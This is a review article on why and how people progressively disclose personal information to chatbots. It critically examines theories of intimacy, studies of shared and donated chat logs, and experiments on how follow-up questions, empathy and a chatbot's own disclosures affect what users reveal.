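# Progressive self-disclosure in conversations with chatbots

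## What is self-disclosure, and why do people confide in machines?

Self-disclosure is telling another party something personal about oneself, whether a fact, an opinion or a feeling. Psychologists have studied it for more than half a century, mostly among friends, couples, and therapists and their clients. People now also disclose to chatbots, which are programs that converse in ordinary language, and often do so gradually. Self-disclosure is progressive when it covers more topics or becomes more intimate within one conversation or across several.

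In an invented example, a woman asks a chatbot to help her write to her manager about starting work at ten instead of nine. So far she has revealed only that she has a job with fixed hours. The chatbot drafts the email and asks whether she would like to give a reason. She answers that her mother moved in after a fall in January and needs help washing and dressing, and that her brother lives too far away to share the work. The chatbot adds a line to the draft, remarks that this is a lot to manage alone, and asks how she is holding up. Although the email doesn't require it, she writes that she cries in the car most mornings, that her doctor put her on antidepressants in March, and that she has not told her husband. Over three messages, her disclosures have moved from her working hours to her family's circumstances, and then to her own mental health and a secret in her marriage.

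That conversation has five turns, a turn being one message by the user or one reply by the chatbot. All five belong to one session, meaning one continuous conversation rather than a series over days or months. The woman's disclosures grew in breadth, the number of areas of life they covered (work, then family, then health and marriage), and in depth, which is how intimate they were. Both of the chatbot's replies contained elicitation, which is anything in a reply that prompts the user to disclose more, whether or not anyone intended it. Elicitation includes both the chatbot's request for a reason, which was useful for the email, and its kind but unnecessary question about how she was holding up.

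Breadth is fairly easy to count, but depth needs a scale. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses one with four levels: public information, personal preferences and self-information, personal meaning, and emotional vulnerability. Small talk that discloses nothing scores zero. A language model assigns the level by checking whether a message discloses information, thoughts or feelings, and how deeply it discloses each. A message with one deep element counts as "personal meaning", and one with two or more counts as "emotional vulnerability". By that rule, the woman's request about her hours is roughly public information, and her last message, which mentions a prescription and the crying, is emotional vulnerability.

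### What theories of intimacy predict

Breadth and depth come from social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor proposed in 1973 to describe how relationships form. They pictured personality as an onion, with tastes and public facts in the outer layers and fears, values and the sense of self further in. As two people get to know each other, they talk about more areas of life and go deeper into each, quickly at first and more slowly later. Throughout, they weigh the relationship's benefits against its drawbacks. If the drawbacks outweigh the benefits, they start to close off areas they had opened, which the theory calls depenetration. According to the reference publisher EBSCO's entry on the theory, critics object to the straight-line progression because people may move back and forth between stages.

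Applied to a chatbot, the theory suggests that users will gradually confide more over many sessions, with little of importance in the first. But it also holds that people open up slowly because confiding is risky, and a chatbot changes the risk. It has no friends in common with the user and doesn't live with them, so a user might confide something deeply personal at once, as people sometimes do with a stranger on a train. The theory fits a confidence in the fifth turn as well as one in the fifth month, so it is more useful for describing disclosure than for predicting it. Kwok and colleagues use it largely for description. They call the sequence of depths across turns a disclosure trajectory, and they hold the current message fixed while varying the trajectory that leads up to it. The language models they tested replied differently to equally deep disclosures depending on what had come before.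 The users in the study were simulated, so the result concerns only the chatbot's half of the exchange.

Reciprocity is the tendency to answer a disclosure, or a show of warmth, with a disclosure of one's own. In reviewing research on people, Kwok and colleagues cite 1975 work by Rubin in which partners matched the intimacy of the disclosures they received, and a 1997 study by Aron and colleagues in which strangers grew closer by working through increasingly personal questions. Small talk does not have the same effect. If the norm of reciprocity extends to machines, people should disclose more to a chatbot that confides something first than to one that only asks questions. Text may strengthen this tendency. *From perception to behavior*, a paper on conversations between people, proposes that readers take a partner's opening disclosure as more intimate in text than face to face, and so answer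 with something more intimate themselves.

A third account, the interpersonal process model that Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver published in 1988, emphasizes the listener's response. When one person discloses something and the other responds, the speaker interprets the response and feels closer if it seems to show understanding (the listener has grasped the situation), validation (the listener accepts and values the speaker) and care. Over repeated exchanges, these impressions form a general sense of how intimate the relationship is.

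In Reis and Shaver's model, the speaker's interpretation of a reply matters more than what the listener actually said. The model can therefore apply to a listener that doesn't understand or care, as long as the speaker takes its reply as understanding and caring. A chatbot that restates a problem accurately, accepts it and sounds concerned should produce closeness and invite the next disclosure, even if it never mentions itself.

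*Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process* (Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco, 1998) tested the model among people by asking students to fill in a short record after every social interaction of ten minutes or longer. The first study lasted a week and analysed records from 69 students. The second lasted two weeks and analysed 3,955 one-to-one interactions recorded by 89 of the 244 students who began. Students felt closer in interactions where they disclosed more and where they thought their partner had disclosed more. Responsiveness explained part of this link. In the second study, the coefficient for self-disclosure fell from 0.31 to 0.22 after controlling for how understood, accepted and cared for the student felt. Most of the link remained, so disclosing seems to go with closeness for other reasons too.

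In the same study, disclosing emotion predicted closeness (coefficient 0.37), but disclosing facts did not (−0.01). This suggests that talking about the woman's brother and her mother's fall would do little for intimacy compared with talking about the crying in the car.

These diaries support the model less directly than later writing on chatbots tends to assume. Each student rated everything at one sitting, so feeling close may have led to disclosure rather than the reverse. Laurenceau and colleagues also measured closeness during the interaction, not what the student said next. It is a reasonable extension of the model that feeling understood leads people to say more, but their data do not test it.

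### Two explanations for confiding in a computer

The theories above concern people. One reason they may also apply to machines is that people treat computers socially without meaning to. Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford built a research programme on this idea in the 1990s. They took an established finding from social psychology, replaced one of the people with a computer, and tested whether the finding still held.

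Moon (2000), in *Intimate Exchanges*, studied self-disclosure through computers in two experiments. The first found that two things affected how likely people were to reveal intimate information: reciprocity, where the computer offered information of its own as well as asking for the user's, and sequence, the order in which the requests came. Sequence should matter if people open up gradually. The second experiment gave evidence that an intimate exchange can change how consumers behave in later interactions. The paper appeared in a journal of consumer research and was about how to get personal information from customers.

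In a longer, four-week study two decades later, *Designing Conversational Agents to Promote Self-Disclosure and Behavior Change* (Lee, 2021) compared chatbots that disclosed a lot about themselves, a little, or nothing. Although the designers had to invent the chatbots' personal details, these disclosures led participants to disclose more deeply, and the effect lasted through the study.

The other answer is that people feel less judged. According to the podcast 99% Invisible, users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot of the 1960s, told it very intimate details. A 1996 meta-analysis by Weisband and Kiesler found that people also disclosed more on computerised questionnaires than in traditional assessments, and that the difference was largest when the information was illegal, unethical or stigmatised. The meta-analysis could not establish why, because a questionnaire on a screen removes the other person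 in the room, the belief that someone is listening and any rapport with an interviewer all at once.

An experiment at the University of Southern California, led by the social psychologist Gale Lucas, separated these. The best-known account is the paper Lucas and colleagues published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2014. *It's Only a Computer*, a conference paper by Gratch, Lucas and colleagues from the same year, sets out the design. Participants spoke aloud with a virtual interviewer, an animated woman on a screen who nodded, offered brief sympathy and asked questions that moved from small talk to symptoms, such as how easily they slept. Nobody else was in the room. The researchers told half the participants that the interviewer was fully automated, and the other half that a person next door was watching and controlling her. Independently of what they were told, some participants got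 the automated version and others got one that a hidden person operated.

Participants who believed they were talking to a computer scored lower than those who believed a human was operating it on fear of negative evaluation (16.54 against 18.61) and on impression management, the effort to present oneself favourably (56.29 against 59.76). Whether a human actually operated the system affected neither score. It affected only how usable participants found the system, which was more usable with a human operator. One participant who had been told of the observers complained, "I would have said a lot more stuff if they weren't there." Lucas's explanation, in USC Today's announcement, was that on any topic people will admit some things anonymously that they would not admit in person.

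The differences are modest, and the one for impression management only just reached statistical significance. The team recruited 239 people but analysed only 154, excluding, among others, those who did not believe what they had been told about the interviewer. Such exclusions can unbalance randomly assigned groups. The conference paper also relied on questionnaires about how people felt, and Gratch and colleagues wanted objective measures of what people disclosed. Still, an independent study had a similar result. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers*, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) ran an online interview for a mock job and changed only whether the interviewer was labelled as a human or a computer. Participants reported the same impressions of the interviewer either way, but they put on more of a social display when it was labelled as human.

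The two explanations are hard to reconcile. If people treated a computer as a person, they should fear its judgement as they would a person's, and a label alone should not matter. If they wanted only freedom from judgement, a paper form would do, and a machine that talks about itself should not elicit more disclosure. Gratch and colleagues saw a way to combine the two with an interviewer that is warm enough to build rapport but that people believe is not observing them as a human would. This combination seems to explain the evidence best, and it describes a modern chatbot rather well.

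This effect may not be stable over time, though. Gratch and colleagues cite work by Vardoulakis in which people who met a virtual character repeatedly became more concerned with looking good, while users of a text-based system became less so. In Lee's study, the chatbot introduced a mental health professional partway through, and participants shared their answers with that person. Those answers were no longer free from human judgement, yet participants continued to disclose as deeply to the chatbot alone. They had been talking to it for some time by then, so trust may have replaced anonymity as their reason for confiding.

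### Three claims that are easily confused

Writing about chatbots and privacy often conflates three claims: that people disclose more over time, that they disclose more than they intended, and that the chatbot caused it. Each can be true without the others. Someone may plan to tell a chatbot about a diagnosis but take twenty minutes to mention it. Someone else may reveal everything in the first message, before the chatbot has replied, and regret it by evening. The woman with the email could be a third case, or she could have been hoping for weeks that somebody would ask.

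To show that people disclose more over time, researchers have to compare early and late messages from the same people. Counts from real conversations allow this comparison, but they can mislead. Long conversations may be long because the people in them came to confide, and some tasks need more detail as they go on. Moon's experiment and the one at Southern California provide little evidence on this question. The virtual interviewer asked its intimate questions after its easy ones, so the script itself called for more personal answers later on.

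Intention is harder to determine because a transcript does not record it. A researcher has to ask people beforehand what they mean to share, or show them afterwards what they shared. An outside reader can judge that a message contained more than the task required, as with the antidepressants and the email, but not whether the person meant to share the extra detail, since people often tell each other unnecessary things on purpose.

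To find out what causes people to confide, researchers need to put the same questions to similar people and vary what those people are responding to. Ive, Yadav and colleagues (2024) made a basic comparison of this kind in *Privacy-Preserving Behaviour of Chatbot Users*. Their 41 participants answered ten scripted questions in a chatbot window and ten in an online form, on randomly assigned topics such as a pet, a graduation ceremony or a morning routine. The researchers scored each answer 0 if it revealed nothing sensitive, 1 if it gave exactly what the question asked for, and 2 if it volunteered more. Higher scores in the chat window than in the form would suggest that the chat format itself leads people to disclose more. They would not show which part of a chatbot's reply has that effect, or whether people would disclose a prescription as readily as a pet's name. To identify the part responsible,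 researchers need to compare chatbots that differ in only one respect, as Lee's did in how much they disclosed about themselves.

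## Do people reveal more as a conversation goes on?

A large recent study suggests that people do reveal more as a conversation goes on. *Chatbot Confessions* (Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues, 2026) found that 60% of the personal details in long chatbot conversations appeared in the last quarter of the conversation. Longer conversations were also more likely to contain personal details, and to contain more serious ones. These results on length are almost no evidence that people become more open, because a longer conversation has more room for details of every kind. The last-quarter result is better evidence, but it could be explained about as well by people giving specifics only when a task needs them, which tends to be late in the conversation.

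### A hundred thousand shared conversations

In August 2025 the researchers collected conversations that users of ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had made public through share links and that search engines had indexed. They analysed only the users' messages in 100,342 of these conversations, 87,035 of which were from ChatGPT.

To detect personal information, software first found items with a fixed format, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and replaced each with a coded placeholder. A language model, gpt-oss:20b, then looked for other personal information, using a list of 44 kinds that ranged from addresses and job details to medication and passwords. The list left out religion, race, political opinion and sexual orientation because people rarely state these outright and the researchers thought them too hard to judge reliably from context.

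The model gave each finding three scores from 1 to 4, for sensitivity (how much harm the information could do), how directly it pointed to a particular person, and whether the text contained the information itself or only referred to it. For directness, a quasi-identifier scored 1, because it helps to identify someone only in combination with other details. A job title or general location scored 2, and an email address scored 4. A finding with no score above 2 was low risk, one whose highest score was 3 was medium, and one with any 4 was high. Findings became critical if the text contained the information itself and it was either extremely sensitive or about health or a child.

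Under these rules, a question about the format of US social security numbers counts as high risk even if the user never types a number. Every conversation was public, so any detail that was actually present scored a 4 and was at least high risk. A low-risk finding should therefore be one where the user alluded to something personal without giving it. Of the 9,623 issues, 7,327 (76%) were low risk, 1,984 were high risk and 247 were critical.

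Overall, 8,131 conversations (8.1%) had at least one issue, with rates of 7% for ChatGPT, 10% for Gemini and 37% for Copilot. A gap that wide probably depends more on which conversations people share from each product, and which links the researchers could find, than on how freely people talk to Copilot.

Three privacy experts checked 200 conversations by hand. They agreed with the model on 83% of the conversations it flagged (its precision), and it caught 69% of the conversations they thought had an issue (its recall). These figures are hard to apply to the full collection because the 200 conversations must have differed from the rest. The model wrongly flagged 14 of the 100 conversations that the experts considered clean. At that rate it would flag at least 14% of any collection, but it flagged only 8.1% of this one. The true share of conversations with an issue could therefore be far from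 8.1%. The model also flagged location, the largest category in the study, about twice as often as the experts did, mostly because it flagged the names of cities.

### What length alone predicts

The model handled very long texts badly, so Mollaeefar and colleagues split any conversation with more than 20,000 characters of user text into chunks of about 15,000. This produced 2,036 conversations with more than one chunk, about 2% of the total. Of these, 407 (20.0%) had an issue, compared with 7.9% of the shorter conversations. The rate kept rising with length. Beyond six chunks it was often above 30%, and beyond twelve it often approached or passed 50%. They describe the risk as accelerating, with each further chunk adding more than the one before.

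Suppose instead that people never open up at all, and that every chunk has the same 7.9% chance of containing an issue, whatever came before it. A conversation of *n* chunks then has at least one issue with probability

1 − (1 − 0.079)ⁿ

which is 22% for three chunks, 39% for six and 63% for twelve. Those are roughly the rates in the study, or higher. The sum also works backwards. A rate of 30% at six chunks implies a risk of about 6% per chunk, and so does a rate of 50% at twelve. The published thresholds are loose, so this is only a rough check, but they give no sign of acceleration.

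The calculation treats a chunk as one short conversation, which favors the claim that people become more open. The median conversation in the collection had 335 characters of user text, and a chunk holds about 45 times as much, so it should be more likely to contain an issue. Judging from the average lengths, the long conversations contain about half of all the user text but at most an eighth of the issues. People revealed less per character in these conversations, perhaps because very long ones include a lot of pasted code and documents.

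The link between length and severity has the same weakness. Conversations with a critical issue had a median of 18 chunks, against 3 for those with only low-risk issues. But the researchers gave each conversation the highest score from any of its chunks, so longer conversations would tend to score higher even if severity didn't rise as they went on. They also had more chances of a false alarm, and one wrong flag in any chunk is enough to mark the whole conversation.

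### The last quarter

In the 407 long conversations with an issue, Mollaeefar and colleagues found most of the 1,182 findings in the last quarter of the conversation. There were 149 in the first quarter, 143 in the second, 181 in the third and 709 in the last. If people were equally likely to reveal something at any point, each quarter would have about 295. Conversation length can't explain the difference, and neither can random detection errors, because false alarms scattered evenly through a conversation would make the quarters more alike.

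Errors in position could explain this result, though. The model labelled each finding with the number of the user's message within its chunk, and the researchers converted that into a position in the whole conversation. The experts who checked the 200 conversations judged whether there was an issue and what kind it was, but not where it was. Even a small mistake in the conversion could greatly affect the result. If some numbers already counted from the start of the conversation, adding the length of the earlier chunks would push those findings towards the end. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but independently checking a few dozen positions would take little work and would settle the question.

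The study also counts findings rather than people. The long conversations with an issue had an average of 2.9 findings each, and their lengths varied widely, with a mean of 8.77 chunks and a median of 4. The last quarter has about 550 more findings than the average of the other three. Fifty-five conversations could produce that surplus if each had ten extra findings at the end, for example because users pasted in a list of customers. The significance test can't rule this out because it treats all 1,182 findings as independent. Averaging the positions of findings within each conversation, and then across conversations, would rule it out by giving each conversation equal weight.

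Even if the pattern is real and widespread, it doesn't fit well with the idea that people gradually grow comfortable. Social penetration theory says people open up fastest at the beginning, but here the counts barely change over the first three quarters of a conversation and then nearly quadruple. Low-risk findings are also more concentrated at the end, with 65% in the last quarter compared with 54% of high-risk ones. If trust were growing, high-risk findings should, if anything, be the more concentrated there.

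Mollaeefar and colleagues suggest that users may become less aware of privacy as a conversation deepens, but they also raise the main alternative, that the patterns "could equally reflect task structure". People may give background first and specifics later, a solution may depend on sensitive information, and complicated problems may need more of it. The researchers call for controlled experiments to decide between these explanations.

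The structure of the task deserves more weight than they give it. In the invented example of the woman who asks her manager for a later start, the draft doesn't need her full name, her employer or the date of the change until she is ready to send it. Once she supplies them, the email is finished and the conversation very likely ends. The details therefore come at the end partly because supplying them completes the task. Sharing may strengthen the effect, since people often share a conversation when it has produced something worth showing, such as a completed letter or CV.

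The scoring makes this worse because it tracks identifying data more closely than intimacy. A postal address in the final draft counts as a high-risk disclosure, while a long account of a failing marriage might barely register if it contains no names. Findings could therefore rise late in a conversation even if it became no more intimate.

### Months of use

The evidence so far comes from single sessions. Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They recruited 300 users who obtained their ChatGPT histories through the right of access in European data protection law and donated them for a small payment. Each user had at least 100 conversations spread over at least 90 days. Half lived in the United States and the rest in Germany, Italy, Spain and France. The histories contain about 825,000 exchanges (one message and its reply), and the analysis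 covers January 2023 to October 2025.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled whether the user revealed personal data in each exchange and which role the user gave ChatGPT: expert advisor, assistant carrying out instructions, or companion. Users revealed personal data in 22% of exchanges and 35% of conversations. The share was more than 35% of exchanges when ChatGPT was a companion, and 18 to 20% when it was an advisor or assistant.

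The labels can't show whether treating a chatbot as a companion makes people confide in it. GPT-4o counted an exchange as companionship if it was social or empathetic, and a user who confides something painful usually gets an empathetic reply, so in some cases the disclosure will have led to the label. Companion conversations also differ from others in subject matter, with role-play accounting for 43% of them and mental health for 24%. A role-played character's divorce is not a disclosure by the user, so *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) instructed its labelling model to ignore whatever users said in character. GPT-4o also made labelling errors. In a sample of 50 conversations, its labels matched the human annotators' 79% of the time for personal data and 72% for the role.

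Early on, 60 to 70% of participants revealed something personal in a given month. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, the figure rose above 90%. What they revealed also became more varied, with a diversity score that rose from about 1.2 in 2023 to 1.8. Participants asked ChatGPT more kinds of questions too. Compared with GPT-3.5 conversations, a larger share of GPT-4o conversations were about health and mental health, and a much smaller share were about programming.

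The monthly share of participants who disclose something has the same flaw as a count of long conversations with an issue, since one disclosure is enough to include someone. Suppose every conversation has a 35% chance of containing personal data. Someone who has three conversations in a month then has a 73% chance of revealing something, and someone who has six has a 92% chance. Heavier use could therefore produce the whole increase without anybody becoming more open. Real disclosures cluster in certain people and conversations, so the actual numbers would differ, but the chance would still rise with use. The range of subjects also grows with use, because a person who makes twenty disclosures will usually touch on more subjects than one who makes five.

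Comparing calendar months also mixes the effects of several changes, because new users joined, OpenAI replaced the underlying model, and ChatGPT gained a better voice mode. The rise of companionship, which Karnam and colleagues emphasise, can explain only a little of the trend in disclosure. By their figures, the average participant's share of companion exchanges rose from 5.7% in May 2024 to 9.1% by the middle of 2025. If companion exchanges contain personal data about 16 percentage points more often than other exchanges, that shift raises the overall rate by around half a percentage point.

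A better measure is how disclosures are spread over each person's history, because it doesn't depend on how much the person uses the chatbot. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) covers 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. A language model found personal information in 34.5% of the messages. The median user had revealed something by 14% of the way through their history. After that, disclosures came at a nearly steady pace. On average, the first half of a user's messages contained 52.2% of their disclosures. If people had opened up over the months, that share would have been clearly below 50%. Zaman and Garimella gave every user equal weight, so a few talkative people could not have produced the result.

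This is the strongest evidence against growth over months, and it fits the rising variety that Karnam and colleagues found. As people use a chatbot for more parts of their lives, they will tell it about more parts of their lives, even if they reveal things at a constant rate and are no more willing to disclose.

The steady pace describes only how often people disclose. A message that mentions a commute counts the same as one that mentions a diagnosis, so disclosures could still become more personal. Kwok and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Skjuve and colleagues in which this did happen over repeated sessions with a chatbot. That qualitative study followed users of Replika, a companion chatbot, who may well differ from people who mostly want help with homework and spreadsheets. Disclosure could also increase within each conversation. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which appears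 to use the same donations, reports 202,590 conversations with about six user messages each, and a rise within every conversation would not show up in an average over hundreds of them.

### Tasks that call for personal details

People reveal a lot even in conversations with no intimacy, such as when they paste in a CV, as we would expect if tasks drive disclosure. In the chat histories that Karnam and colleagues studied, more than half of the conversations about drafting emails and searching for jobs contained personal data, about the same share as in conversations about health and mental health.

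The pattern goes back to the early days of ChatGPT. In *Trust No Bot*, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024) studied a sample of 5,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat users got free access to the models in return for permission to publish what they typed. The sample included no more than one conversation from each IP address. The researchers used GPT-4 to label the conversations by task (21 categories, such as translation, code editing and personal advice) and by sensitive topic (11 categories, including health, finances, sexual content, relationships and job or visa applications). They spot-checked the labels and found nearly nine in ten correct.

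A commercial detector found identifying details in more than 70% of user queries in WildChat, despite an earlier attempt to remove them from the dataset. Most were names of people and organisations, and many of the names in stories were probably made up. Identifying details appeared in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. Someone who wants a letter translated pastes the whole letter, including names and addresses, and someone who wants a bug fixed may paste a file with the author's email address at the top. Because these details are part of the pasted text, often in the first message, they don't show how much the user trusts the chatbot.

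The detector also missed sensitive subjects that standard detectors aren't designed to find, such as sexual preferences or drug use. Almost 15% of queries touched on one of these subjects, which is a large part of why later studies use language models to find disclosures.

Mireshghallah and colleagues labelled whole conversations, so their results don't show when in a conversation people revealed anything. WildChat would also be a poor source for studying this, because its users generally had little time to open up. In a later version of the collection, Karnam and colleagues counted 2.6 million users, nearly 95% of whom had only one conversation. The average conversation had 1.7 exchanges.

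The four studies give very different answers to the simple question of how often people reveal personal information, mainly because they counted different things:

| Study | Conversations | What counted | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | WildChat, sample of 5,000 | Identifying details, including names | Over 70% of queries |
| Mollaeefar and colleagues | 100,342 with public links | Any of 44 kinds of private information, excluding public figures | 8.1% of conversations |
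| Karnam and colleagues | About 135,000 from 300 donors | Personal data as European law defines it | 35% of conversations |
| Zaman and Garimella | 1.24 million donated messages | Any of 20 kinds of personal information | 34.5% of messages |

Comparing rows of this table is therefore nearly meaningless, but a rise or fall within one study that uses the same definition throughout is more informative.

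### Telling comfort from need

Each collection is missing people or conversations that matter here. Conversations shared through public links exclude most of what users wanted to keep private, which is why Mollaeefar and colleagues consider their rate a lower bound. WildChat's users knew that strangers would read their messages, and some may have chosen it to hide activity that could have got them banned elsewhere. Donated histories give a fuller picture, but donors know what is in them when they decide whether to donate, so someone who told ChatGPT about an affair may well turn down five dollars for the transcript. Karnam and colleagues also required months of use, so their sample excludes people who tried ChatGPT and gave up on it.

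A more important omission for the question of timing is the chatbots' replies. Mollaeefar and colleagues discarded them, and Zaman and Garimella analysed only what users wrote, so a late disclosure that answers a direct question looks the same as one the user volunteered. None of the four studies recorded whether the task required the detail, either, so readers cannot tell a user who has relaxed from one who has reached the part of the form that asks for an address.

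More data of the same kind won't fix this because, as Kwok and colleagues point out, the depth, length, topic and order of disclosures tend to change together in natural conversations. Even in their own experiment with simulated users, which varied one property at a time, some properties were hard to separate. Chatbots behaved differently in 85 of 416 comparisons when both the depth of earlier disclosures and the number of deep messages changed, but in 10 of 1,248 when only the average depth changed. Still, researchers can use the same approach of varying one property at a time with real people.

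An experiment with real users could give everyone the same task, such as writing to an employer about time off for a family problem. Half would start the task immediately, while the other half would first spend twenty turns with the same chatbot on something neutral, like planning meals. During the task, the chatbot would ask both groups the same questions in the same order. Before seeing any transcripts, raters would list the details that the letter needs. They would then count all other personal details in each transcript, without knowing which group it came from.

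If time with a chatbot makes people comfortable, the group that started late should volunteer more that the letter didn't need, whereas the groups should volunteer similar amounts if the task drives disclosure. A second version could ask for a particular detail, such as the relative's illness, at the beginning of the task instead of the end. If people then disclose it earlier, task structure explains the timing. Everyone would have to finish, because uncomfortable people tend to leave, and losing them would make the late group look more open than it is.

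A study lasting months would apply the same approach by repeating comparable tasks at intervals and shuffling their order, so that the most personal one doesn't always come last. It should also measure what people feel they have disclosed, which may not match what they typed. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised chatbots affect people over time, uses questionnaires to measure what people feel they have disclosed and automatic detection to measure disclosure in their messages.

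Researchers who already have donated chat histories could try a weaker version now. They could compare each person's requests for help with an email at the start of a conversation with that person's requests after twenty turns about something else. This would hold the person and the type of task constant, though the two sets would still differ in other ways because people choose when to ask.

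## How do a chatbot's replies draw out more personal detail?

Experiments provide fairly good evidence that some features of a chatbot's reply make people's answers longer. There is much weaker evidence that they make the answers more intimate. Trust is a popular explanation for why people confide, but it has found little support.

The answer depends heavily on what researchers measure. In some studies, people imagine using a chatbot and rate how willing they would be to share something with it. In others, they recall what they have told chatbots in the past. Fewer studies observe what people actually type or say. In *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) observed what 222 people disclosed in an online experiment and found that sharing works differently from the intention to share.

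### Follow-up questions

The most direct way for a chatbot to get more detail is to ask for it, and the kind of question affects the kind of detail. In *Chatbots for Data Collection in Surveys*, Jacobsen, Cox and colleagues (2025) compared four types of follow-up question, or probe, that human interviewers use. If someone writes that technology can be stressful, the chatbot could ask what they were doing when they felt stressed (a descriptive probe), ask for a recent example (idiographic), ask what "stressful" means to them (clarifying), or ask why they think technology has this effect (explanatory).

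The idiographic probe, which asks the user for an example, probably increases exposure the most. Exposure is everything that someone could learn about the user from the conversation. Research on memory distinguishes general memories, which summarise many similar experiences, from detailed memories of single events. Asking for an example moves a person from the summary to an event, which has a date, a place and other people in it. A woman who tells a chatbot that caring for her mother makes mornings difficult has revealed little that could identify her. If the chatbot asks about the last difficult morning, she may mention the name of the clinic, the date of the appointment and the meeting she missed, all of which are quasi-identifiers.

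Jacobsen and colleagues tested the probes in a survey about stress caused by technology. A chatbot running on GPT-4o used one kind of probe with each of 64 participants, and the researchers assessed how informative, relevant, specific and clear the answers were. The probes helped collect high-quality answers, and different ones were effective at different stages of research. But every group got some kind of probe, so comparing the groups can't show how much less people would have said without any. The study also assessed the quality of answers rather than their intimacy, and an answer can meet all four criteria without revealing anything personal.

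### Empathy and validation

Questions may also work indirectly, by making users feel understood. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 American chatbot users for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Participants saw it as a sign of understanding when a chatbot asked an insightful follow-up question, remembered what they had told it, or suggested a reason for their feelings that they hadn't mentioned. One said this made them feel "seen and understood" and more willing to explain what had happened in their past. In *Tailored to you*, people whose chatbot had memory shared more opinions and personal experiences than a control group.

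Almost all the interviewees said they had told chatbots more when the replies seemed empathic, and some had talked about trauma or bereavement. Yet almost all regarded a chatbot's empathy as a programmed imitation, and most thought it could neither share their feelings nor care about them. Their disclosure mostly fits Reis and Shaver's model of intimacy, except that the model includes a sense that the listener cares, and these interviewees seem to have opened up without it.

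Participants reacted differently to knowing that the empathy was artificial. One found it easier to confide in a computer program because it spared them embarrassment, while another said they would be less open about their trauma with a chatbot that seemed fake. A few assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would take more care of their data, which is risky to infer from its tone. When a chatbot had failed at a task and then sympathized with the user's irritation instead of addressing the problem, a few participants felt manipulated, and one said it made them less open.

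These findings are all self-reported. Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had experienced empathy from a chatbot, told them the study was about empathy, and asked them directly whether the chatbot's empathy had affected what they shared. The interviews are good evidence of how empathy might work, but not of how large its effect is.

In *A Robot That Listens*, Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025) observed disclosure directly by analysing conversations between 60 people and a robot. The robot asked everyone the same nine questions, which ranged from what a perfect day would be like to their most terrible memory. With a third of the participants, it only asked the questions. With another third, it also made short remarks while they spoke, such as "oh wow" or "oh no", to match the mood of what they said. With the rest, it made these remarks and then responded to each answer by paraphrasing it,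 reflecting the feelings in it and accepting it without judgement. GPT-4o wrote these responses and was instructed not to ask questions, so the experiment is a good way to separate listening from asking.

People talked significantly more to a robot that made short remarks and paraphrased than to one that only asked questions, with medians of 625.5 and 249 utterances. The median for a robot that made short remarks without paraphrasing was 499.5, which was not significantly different from either. These numbers are so high for nine questions that the unit is probably words.

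The depth of the answers hardly changed. On a scale from 1 to 3, the median score for feelings was 1.44 with the robot that only asked questions and 1.76 with the one that paraphrased. For information, the medians were 2.0 and 2.29. The main tests found no significant differences. Tran and colleagues nevertheless conclude that active listening leads to deeper disclosure, because a second test, which looked for a steady rise across the three conditions, gave p-values of 0.046 for feelings and 0.049 for information. But they ran this test on three scores, and neither result would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Sixty people may have been too few to detect a modest effect, but the study provides much stronger evidence for longer answers than for more intimate ones.

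Participants who heard paraphrases felt more listened to, but they didn't feel closer to the robot, trust it more or find it significantly more empathic. The paraphrasing robot also got higher ratings for trying to get to know participants than the robot that made only short remarks. Both asked the same questions, so people can apparently take a good paraphrase as a sign of curiosity.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to text, where the chatbot doesn't interject with phrases like "oh no" while the user is typing. IWM's *What users choose to share*, a research project that runs until the end of 2026, compares a supportive, partner-like chatbot with a formal, expert-like one. It has no results yet, but it will analyse the conversations as well as the questionnaires.

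### What the chatbot discloses about itself

A chatbot can also confide something first, as in Lee's study, and rely on the user to reciprocate. Liang, Shi and colleagues report in *Dialoging Resonance* (2021) that this drew out deeper thoughts and more feelings on sensitive topics in an earlier paper by Lee, Yamashita and colleagues, *I Hear You, I Feel You* (2020).

Liang and colleagues studied which kinds of disclosure have this effect. They recruited 372 film lovers online to chat with a bot about films and the COVID-19 pandemic, and at the end of each conversation the bot recommended a film or a way to relax. One version of the bot shared only facts about itself, such as that it remembered watching *Titanic*. A second also gave opinions, and a third also expressed feelings, for example that good films relaxed it after a long day's work. A fourth, adaptive version started with facts and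 then went only as deep as the user had already gone.

A classifier labelled the users' messages as factual, cognitive (giving an opinion or a reason) or emotional. People gave opinions or expressed feelings more often after the bot had done so, and they also wrote more. In conversations about films, replies averaged 6.7 words after a factual statement by the bot and 8.9 after an emotional one; in those about the pandemic, they averaged 9.7 and 12.4. People usually stayed one or two levels shallower than the bot, so Liang and colleagues suggested that designers who want more disclosure should have the bot go deeper than they expect users to.

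The researchers observed these disclosures rather than asking users about them, but they defined emotional disclosure loosely. Exclamation marks, emoji and words like "wow" and "lol" all counted, so users who picked up the bot's chatty tone would seem to be confiding more. In one message labelled as emotional, the user says only that good films make them feel better. The researchers also pooled messages from three versions of the bot and sorted them by what the bot had just said, so some of the difference could come from the topics on which the bot expressed feelings. The analysis excluded the adaptive version, so it doesn't show whether a bot that leads draws out more disclosure than one that follows.

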